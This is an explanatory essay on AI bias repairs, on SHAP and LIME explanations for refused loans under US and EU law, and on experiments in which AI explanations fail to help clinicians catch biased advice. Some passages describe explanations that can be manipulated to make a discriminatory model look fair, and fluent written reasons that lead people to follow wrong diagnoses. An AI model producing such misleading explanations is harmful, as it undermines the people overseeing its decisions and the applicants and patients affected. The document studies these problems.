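Each of these repairs fits the test for bias more closely than it fits the goal of reducing bias. The fit is exact for word vectors, where the repair subtracts the number that measures bias. It is looser in preference training, where raters reject the prejudice they can see in an answer. Standard bias tests measure much the same thing, so both raters and tests can miss a model's response to dialect. The anti-bias instructions worked on short, simple prompts, the kind researchers had tested them on.

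Developers could optimise for the critics' tests in the same way. They could train a model to divide words evenly between Julia and Ben, which would bring its association score to zero without changing whom it recommends for a job. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a score of zero, since a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They treat the score as a sign of where to look for biased decisions.

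Defenders of these repairs can reply that reducing open bias is worthwhile in itself. A chatbot that calls Black people lazy insults its users and may spread the stereotype, whatever its hidden associations. Hofmann and colleagues found that preference training made such answers much less likely and did not significantly worsen judgements of dialect speakers. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly argued, about word vectors, that software should at least not amplify society's biases.

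This reply is sound as long as developers claim only what they have tested. Hofmann and colleagues worry that people will take the decline in open prejudice to mean that the whole problem is gone. A company might then use a polite chatbot to screen job applications, and applicants rejected because of their dialect would not see any offensive language.

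## SHAP and LIME as reasons for a refused loan

When a lender refuses an application, the law in the United States and the European Union often gives the applicant a right to know why. If a complex model made the decision, nobody can find the reasons just by inspecting it. Lenders can use SHAP or LIME, the two feature attribution methods that Kaye and Dixon criticised, to score how each input affected the decision, then list the inputs that counted most against the applicant as the reasons. The list's accuracy depends partly on software settings that the applicant never sees.

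### What a US lender must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name a factor even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

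The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. These methods suit a scorecard, a simple model that adds up points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and give the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
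|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 22 | 2 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 70 | 30 | 58 | 18 |

In this invented example, the main reason is payment history by one method and existing debt by the other. Both are acceptable under the interpretation. So even a model that anyone can read has no single correct list of reasons, because the list depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

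The CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the duty applies to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and a 2023 circular covered the proper use of sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has since explained how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

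The duty remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The regulation's appendix also warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on a standard form if it wasn't the one they used, according to a copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026. For example, a lender that accepts references only from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

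### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players in Shapley's game and the model's output as the payoff they share. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's average output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known. With *N* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1 ÷ *N*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(inputs before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(inputs before *i*)]

The software starts with no information about the applicant, so its first estimate is the average output for everyone. It then adds the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the estimate. The size of each change depends on which inputs have already been added, so the software repeats this for every possible order (*N*! of them) and averages each input's changes. The resulting numbers always add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average.

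The Shapley value is the only way to divide the payoff that meets three conditions. Players who always contribute the same amount get the same share, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and a player's shares in two games add up to their share in the combined game. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that the third condition makes sense mainly for models that add up their inputs.

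SHAP works well for a scorecard. Each factor's attribution is the applicant's points minus the average points, so the applicant above gets −15, −10 and −5. This is the same as the CFPB's comparison with all applicants.

SHAP values are harder to interpret when a model does more than add. Suppose a model multiplies two unrelated inputs that each average zero, and an applicant's values are 10 and 0.1. The output is 1, and SHAP gives each input 0.5. But raising the smaller value by 1 would raise the output by 10, while raising the larger one by 1 would raise it by 0.1. The equal shares are correct by the formula, but the applicant can't tell from them which input to try to change.

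### What replaces a missing input

A model usually can't run with some of its inputs blank, so the software has to fill in the unknown ones to calculate *v*(*S*). The *interventional* version of SHAP takes values from the population at large, whatever the known inputs are. The *conditional* version takes them only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. The choice of version can determine which factors appear in a refusal letter.

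Suppose two credit bureaus, A and B, each record a 1 if a person has missed a payment and a 0 if not. The two records always agree, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. The model uses only bureau A's record, and outputs 1 (refusal) if that record is 1 and 0 (approval) if it is 0. An applicant has a 1 in both records.

| What the software knows | *v*, interventional | *v*, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
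| Record A only | 1 | 1 |
| Record B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both records | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the software is given record B alone. The interventional version fills in record A at random, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional version fills in a 1 because the records always agree, so refusal is certain.

The two records can come in either order. In the interventional version, record A moves the output from 0.5 to 1 in both orders and record B never moves it, so their attributions are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever record comes first moves the output by the full 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each record's attribution is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25.

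A lender using the conditional version could therefore name bureau B's record as a reason, although the model never used it. That conflicts with the CFPB's requirement that reasons relate only to factors the system scored. The conditional version can also hide a real reason. Suppose a model adds two unrelated factors, each contributing 0.5 to an applicant's refusal. If the data includes a second copy of one factor, that factor's share is split into 0.25 for each copy, and both rank below the other factor, even though the model's decisions don't change. A lender that reports only the top four reasons could omit an important one this way.

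The interventional version avoids naming an input the model ignores, but it tests the model on people who can't exist. Suppose a model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, so the ratio is 0.5. If the software treats the ratio as unknown, it might fill in 0.1 from someone else and run the model on a person whose figures contradict each other. The training data included no such people, so the model's outputs may be arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They add that explanations can be manipulated to make a discriminatory model look fair.

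A lender can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version it has. KernelSHAP, which works with any type of model, is conditional by definition, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the software approximates it by filling in missing inputs independently of the known ones, which makes it interventional in practice. The form of TreeSHAP they describe, a faster method for models built from decision trees, comes closer to the conditional calculation.

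### Why a zero for race does not show fairness

The same arithmetic applies to a model that uses postcode but not race. Let record A be the applicant's postcode and record B their race, and suppose there are two areas, one where everyone is Black and one where everyone is white. If the model refuses everyone from the first area, it refuses every Black applicant and no white ones, yet interventional SHAP still gives race a value of zero. In ordinary use, race would not appear in the explanation at all, because the software lists only the model's inputs.

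Real postcodes track race less closely, but race would get a zero however closely they tracked it. The zero confirms that the model doesn't read the race column, which the lender already knew. A lender could show a regulator the zero as evidence of equal treatment even when its pattern of decisions amounts to redlining, the old practice of denying credit to people in Black neighbourhoods.

If the software includes race among the players, the conditional version gives it 0.25, which shows the connection. But a positive number doesn't prove discrimination either, because race would also get some credit if the model used only missed payments and these were more common in one group. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could give different results depending on which of two matching columns the auditor includes. Comparing approval rates between groups is a more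 direct test.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A refusal letter that lists "rental history" may name the right input without disclosing that it can act as a proxy.

### How LIME fits a line

LIME leaves the average applicant out of it and looks only at people similar to the one refused. It creates many imaginary applicants by making small random changes to the real one's details, and runs the model on each. It then fits the straight-line formula that best matches the model's answers:

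model's output ≈ *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub> × input 1 + *b*<sub>2</sub> × input 2 + …

The fit gives the most weight to the imaginary applicants closest to the real one, and a penalty on large coefficients keeps the formula simple. The coefficients, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on, are the explanation. Each is an estimate of how much the output changes when its input rises by one unit.

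Someone has to decide how far the imaginary applicants may differ from the real one. Suppose a model's score depends only on the share of income spent on debt payments. The score is 60 for shares up to 40%, then falls steadily to 40 at a share of 50%, and stays at 40 above that. The pass mark is 50. An applicant with a share of 52% scores 40 and is refused.

If LIME samples only debt shares of 51% and 53%, the score is 40 both times. The fitted line is therefore flat, and debt appears not to matter, although it is the only thing the model uses. If LIME samples 42% and 62% instead, the scores are 56 and 40, and the line falls by 0.8 points for each percentage point of debt. If the average applicant scores 55, SHAP instead assigns debt a value of −15.

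All of these results are calculated correctly. The narrow version of LIME shows that a tiny change in debt would make no difference, and SHAP shows how far the applicant falls below the average. But the applicant probably wants to know that reducing the share to 45% would be enough to pass, and neither tool shows this.

### Which explanation is right

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreements like this as common enough to be a basic feature of the field. A single decision can have several explanations, each reasonable by its own standard. Even the same method can give different explanations of one decision. With 20 inputs, SHAP has over a million combinations to consider, so the software usually works from a random sample. In one of the paper's examples, a lender runs approximate SHAP twice on the same refusal and gets two different sets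 of "important" inputs. A larger sample would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't settle which method to use. A lender could in principle try several methods and send the applicant the list it found least awkward.

Shapley values can be misleading even when they are calculated exactly. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has defaulted on a loan and anyone without a job. Half of applicants have defaulted, half have no job, and the two are independent. An applicant who has defaulted but has a job would be refused with or without the job. The Shapley values are +0.375 for the default and −0.125 for the job, which wrongly suggests that the job helped the applicant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of this kind, as well as cases in which an input that does matter gets a zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for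 yes-or-no models with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one.

In both papers, an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. SHAP can fairly be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to measure this. Having a job does make refusal less likely on average, which is what the value of −0.125 means. But that defence doesn't help a lender that has to state the reasons for one particular refusal.

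Another criticism of SHAP and LIME matters less for refusal letters. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises both methods for giving importance to suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no connection with the outcome but help a model predict it. Suppose incomes reported in January are too high because they include Christmas bonuses. The month of application has no connection with repayment, but a model can predict better if it deducts a few points from January applicants to compensate. Because the model did use the month, US rules require the lender to say so if it was a principal reason for a refusal, just as with the age of a car.

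Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The month of application correctly explains the refusal but is misleading as a reason the person is not creditworthy. Regulation B requires lenders to explain only the refusal, but an applicant may well read the letter as explaining both.

### Whether attributions show what to change

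Many applicants want to know what to do differently next time. A positive or negative attribution compares the applicant with an average. It doesn't show what would happen if an input changed, even though it looks like advice.

Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, *x*, which follows a bell curve centred on zero. The model's score is 2 − (*x* − 1)². Someone with *x* = 1 gets a score of 2, compared with an average of 0, so SHAP gives *x* a value of +2. The score is highest at *x* = 1, so any change in *x* would lower it, but that person might conclude from the +2 that a higher *x* would raise it.

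In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They construct pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near an applicant but receive the same attribution. This works even with a single input. Suppose a score depends only on how many credit accounts a person has, and equal numbers of people have one, two, three, four and five accounts.

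| Number of accounts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model R | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Score from model F | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

An applicant with three accounts scores 30 under either model, 10 below the average, so SHAP gives −10 both times. Opening a fourth account would raise the score to 40 under model R and lower it to 20 under model F. Nobody can tell from the −10 which model the lender has.

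The theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of the inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP has both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

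The theorem also has two conditions, one on the data and one on the type of model. The input must be able to take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the comparison data must include some people outside the small range that the question is about. The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but a scorecard that only adds points in proportion to each input does not. A model that the lender has forced to give higher scores for higher incomes also fails it, at least for questions about whether more income helps, because the answer is known in advance.

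Under these conditions, using the attribution is "no better than random guessing" in a precise sense. Suppose someone tries to tell from the attribution whether raising an input would raise or lower the score. Take their success rate on the hardest model of each kind. The theorem says that

worst success rate on rising models + worst success rate on falling models ≤ 100%

A coin flip achieves 50% and 50%, and always answering "it would rise" achieves 100% and 0%. Neither method uses any information about the model, yet no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

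This result concerns guarantees, so it doesn't mean that SHAP points in the wrong direction half the time in practice. A method can fail on odd models like R and F and still do well on the ones lenders use. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance across a family of simple curves, and found that the sign of the attribution disagreed with the true direction between a quarter and half of the time.

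They then trained small neural networks on five standard tables of data, one of which recorded credit approvals. For 20 cases in each, they moved every numerical input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and noted how the model's output changed. They used the results to check whether the attributions correctly showed the direction of each input's effect and whether it had much effect at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all the experiments, which also included three sets of images. LIME sometimes did much better on the tables but at other times did no better than guessing, and there was no way to know beforehand which it would be.

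For lending, this evidence is suggestive but limited, because it comes from one credit data set and from neural networks that were about 80% accurate on it. The experiments also left out XGBoost and random forests, which are built from decision trees and which Martens and colleagues name among the most advanced models for this type of data.

### How data scientists read the numbers

A lender's staff could guard against these errors if they understood the numbers. But Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misread SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

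They also describe fieldwork at a company where managers saw a list of a new model's most important inputs. Several matched the managers' business instincts, so they declared the model useful. When other inputs looked strange, a data scientist told them that models use complicated mathematics and may find things that people don't know. Treating strange inputs as discoveries meant that nothing on the list could count against the model, although those inputs could equally have been mistakes in the data.

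### Asking the model a precise question

Attributions are easier to defend as a tool for finding faults. Suppose a developer runs SHAP on a lending model and finds that the application number, which should have no effect, has a large one. The developer can then remove the column, retrain the model and see whether its decisions change. If the attribution was misleading, the developer has lost some time, but no applicant has received a false reason. Martens and colleagues list debugging and better training data among the legitimate uses of explanations. Even Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values may help people decide what to investigate, though they doubt that people can use the values to answer a specific question directly.

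When the question is specific, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out whether a model uses an input, someone can change that input many times and check whether the output changes. If the model's output never changes faster than its input, their formula gives five random tries about a 92% chance of detecting an input that can shift the output by 1% when it changes by up to 5%, and the test never raises a false alarm. The number of tries needed rises steeply when inputs may act together. Checking ten at once takes roughly 20,000 tries for a detection rate of over 90%, which is still feasible for a lender with access to its own model.

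The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has suggested something similar for applicants in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that produced the assessment told her that certain social and demographic data had been "given equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this did not satisfy her right under EU data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

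The Austrian courts then needed to know what would meet it. A court-appointed expert proposed giving her the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores the firm had calculated in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough of an explanation. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

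The Court's approach requires more than Regulation B, which lets a lender give only "existing debt" as the reason. A chart of SHAP values would probably not be enough either, because it shows how much each input contributed compared with an average, but not what would have changed the result. Martens and colleagues use a SHAP explanation sent to an ordinary applicant as their example of an incoherent explanation. In the debt example, a lender could simply run the model with lower debt and tell the applicant that a share of 45% would have passed.

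Statements of this kind have limits too. An applicant might pass by reducing debt, earning more or waiting a year, and the lender chooses which of these to mention. Some changes are impossible, such as immediately becoming several years older. Others can't happen on their own. If an applicant's income rises and their debt stays the same, the ratio between them also changes. The statement is true only while the lender keeps the same model.

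None of these explanations shows whether the data was correct. If an applicant's record wrongly lists a missed payment, "missed payment" can still be an accurate explanation of why the model refused the loan. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Applicants who see the data still won't know how the model weighed it, but they can catch errors that even a perfectly faithful explanation would repeat.

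### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the experts Kaye and Dixon consulted, argued in a 2019 paper that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and build models that people can understand from the start. This would avoid most of these problems. A separate explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation as the model. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the applicant can't know whether theirs is one of them.

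The scorecard at the start of this section is the kind of model she has in mind. The lender gets the reasons by subtraction, without imaginary applicants or random sampling. It still has to choose a comparison group, but it can state that choice in one sentence, and anyone with the points table can check the result.

The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, so lenders using them would refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who will default. Rudin replies that for data with meaningful columns, such as credit records, a carefully built interpretable model is often about as accurate as a complex one. Martens and colleagues think more highly of complex models, crediting them with "remarkable predictive performance". A lender can train both kinds on its own records and compare their accuracy. If the difference is small, it has little reason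 to choose a complex model whose explanations may be wrong.

A readable model can still discriminate. A scorecard that deducts 20 points for certain postcodes could exclude as many Black applicants as a neural network would. But the deduction is visible in the scorecard, so a regulator can question it without first deciding which version of SHAP to trust.

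## Showing explanations to doctors so that they catch AI errors

Unlike loan applicants, who can rarely overrule a model, doctors usually can, so explanations are a popular safeguard in medicine. Doctors who see an AI system's reasons are expected to notice bad ones and reject the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The safeguard works only if explanations make doctors less likely to follow wrong advice.

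### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

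Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with help from AI. In three of the six, the advice came from a reasonably accurate model, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

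Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model cut doctors' accuracy to about 62%, and the heatmaps raised it only to about 64%. Chance could easily explain that gain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be well short of the 11.3 points lost.

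When the biased model used age to diagnose pneumonia, its heatmap highlighted bone outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Feature attributions such as SHAP and LIME are sometimes wrong about the model, but this heatmap was not. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model, but not what the model inferred from them, so clinicians had to work out that highlighted bone meant the model was responding to age. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so many would not have been looking for such a pattern.

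Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight measured whether people understood or trusted the explanations, which doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

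### Skin images and written explanations

Language models can put an explanation into sentences, which should be easier to follow than a coloured X-ray. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of explanation on skin images in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged 12 images as either melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the images and wrong about two.

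All participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
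| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People followed the AI's advice more often when it came with a written explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong, so these explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm, compared with showing the prediction alone, was statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy between the four formats were not.

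The overall column depends on how often the AI is right. If *q* is that share, then

overall change = *q* × change when right + (1 − *q*) × change when wrong

For written explanations, this is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would give worse results than bare predictions when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. So an experiment with an accurate AI can make an explanation look helpful even if the explanation makes people worse at catching errors.

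The overall gain also came mostly from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the images showed moles and half showed melanomas, the overall gain implies that accuracy rose by only about one point on melanomas, where a mistake could delay cancer treatment.

Another fix in Xu and colleagues' study worked better. They had trained the melanoma model to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, using an adversarial method similar to the adversarial debiasing in fairness toolkits. With the model's help, the difference in lay people's accuracy between skin tones shrank from 3.2 to 1.7 points, even though the written explanations misled some of these same people. Overall accuracy rose by far more than the gap changed, so patients in both groups benefited.

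The benefit may depend on the model's accuracy as well as its balance. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which a 47% accurate AI widened the gap between skin tones in doctors' diagnoses and an 84% accurate one narrowed it.

### Were the doctors resilient?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from an image, without a list to choose from. Most of the images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

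Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. AI raised this by 21.5 points and narrowed the accuracy gap between skin tones from 4.5 to 2.7 points. Accuracy rose most, by 25.8 points, when doctors saw only the AI's prediction. It rose by 17.7 points with written explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by only about 0 to 2 points, whatever the format. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the doctors, because they can check an explanation against what they already know.

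But doctors who were right only about one time in nine had few correct answers for the AI to overturn, so their accuracy could not have dropped by 21 points as lay people's did. To allow for the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave it to 320 medical students. They found more "deferential" participants, defined as people who were right only when the AI was right, among the students than among the doctors. That definition also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. If the AI got two cases wrong, a doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss both about 78% of the time. The comparison with students supports the idea that expertise helps, but it doesn't show how well doctors would resist bad advice on cases they can normally diagnose.

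Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on such cases. Their participants started at 73% and lost 11 points to biased advice.

Xu and colleagues also had some participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's first. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for either lay people or doctors. Seeing the advice first tended to increase the share of deferential participants, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people (not significant) and by 19 points among doctors with written explanations. With 153 doctors split between eight conditions, 19 points is only three or four people. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first, which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify.

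### Radiologists and innovation judges

Written reasons did better in an experiment with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

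| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possibilities | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step version did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them find and correct the model's errors. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step. Radiologists who always followed the advice would have gained five points from that alone. The remaining difference is small, and the 7.2-point advantage was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and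 other characteristics.

In most jobs, people make judgments that can't be checked against a laboratory test or confirmed diagnosis. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who screened 48 entries to a health contest run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The screeners were 72 experts (employees, sponsors or reviewers of the programme) and 156 community volunteers. They screened entries without AI help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

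Screeners with AI were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. GPT-4's written reasons made no difference when it applied objective criteria, but on subjective criteria, screeners followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those without. Experts were as susceptible as volunteers. A screener can check a factual claim against the application, but has much less to check when the model calls an idea unoriginal.

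The extra compliance did not produce better choices. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and finds that AI improved screening with or without reasons, but adding reasons did not improve the quality of decisions. The 2026 version is more negative. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions, and the explanations led screeners to reject more entries that an expert panel would have passed. The panel's opinion is the only standard of correctness, so some of those rejections may be reasonable disagreements rather than errors.

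### Why fluent reasons persuade

Explanations help someone judge advice only if they differ between good and bad advice. Suppose an AI is right in ten of 12 cases, or odds of 5 to 1. If its explanations sound convincing 90% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 5 × 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or 5.3 to 1. The chance that the AI is right rises only from 83% to 84%, so a reader who becomes much more confident than that is mistaken. If wrong answers sounded convincing only 30% of the time, a convincing explanation would raise the chance to 94% and an unconvincing one would lower it to 42%, which would be a good reason to reject the advice.

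Language models write fluent explanations whether the AI's diagnosis is right or wrong. Xu and colleagues describe a harmless but unusual-looking mole that the AI labelled a melanoma. GPT-4V generated the explanation that one half of the mole did not match the other, a standard warning sign of melanoma. This sounded reasonable because the mole did look odd. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature can also change what people see, so that an ambiguous edge starts to look like an "irregular border". When the AI was right, lay people gained about 12 points more from written explanations that dermatologists had rated poor than from heatmaps with the same rating, so the persuasion didn't depend much on the content.

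People can also read an explanation instead of checking the AI's advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people who received explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked the explanations, but did not accept significantly more advice or feel significantly more confident.

AI advice can inflate people's confidence even when it comes without an explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people difficult questions that the AI answered incorrectly. People could always decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident.

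Written explanations also made the doctors in Xu and colleagues' study slightly more confident, but their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 for doctors without AI). Doctors who know when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, so written explanations may be worthwhile even though they raised accuracy less than predictions alone did.

### When explanations help

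People are more likely to examine an explanation if that is easier than doing the task themselves, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*. In one experiment it describes, people could check an AI's answer about a text by reading the text or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so people tended to accept the answer. A box around a hairline fracture might make checking easier, since a radiologist can look at that spot and see whether the bone is broken. With a coloured patch over a cloudy lung, the doctor still has to work out what the cloud is.

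Explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment in which non-experts overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong predictions when they had explanations and 65.8% when they did not. With explanations, they also followed slightly more of its correct predictions (95.2% against 92.9%). Persuasion alone can't explain this result, because it would have made people accept more of the wrong predictions too.

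Many favourable results don't show that explanations help doctors catch AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would have raised their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the researchers warn that this is not evidence that people became better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

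It may also help to tell people directly which problem to look for. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control how biased the advice was, so they don't know how well such explanations would work with a real system. But clinicians might well have done better with a sentence saying that the model relied on age than with a heatmap of the patient's bones.

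### Designs that reduce overreliance

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an earlier study, *To trust or to think*, which found that they can reduce overreliance. Examples include asking doctors to record their own diagnosis first and asking people to give a reason for their decision. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised test in which students received eight AI suggestions about their writing, four of them flawed, and one group had to justify each decision to accept or reject. These designs add work deliberately, but the work takes time that a busy hospital may not have.

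Incentives can help too. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people who worked without AI. Doctors already have strong reasons to avoid mistakes, so incentives may help less in a hospital than in an online experiment.

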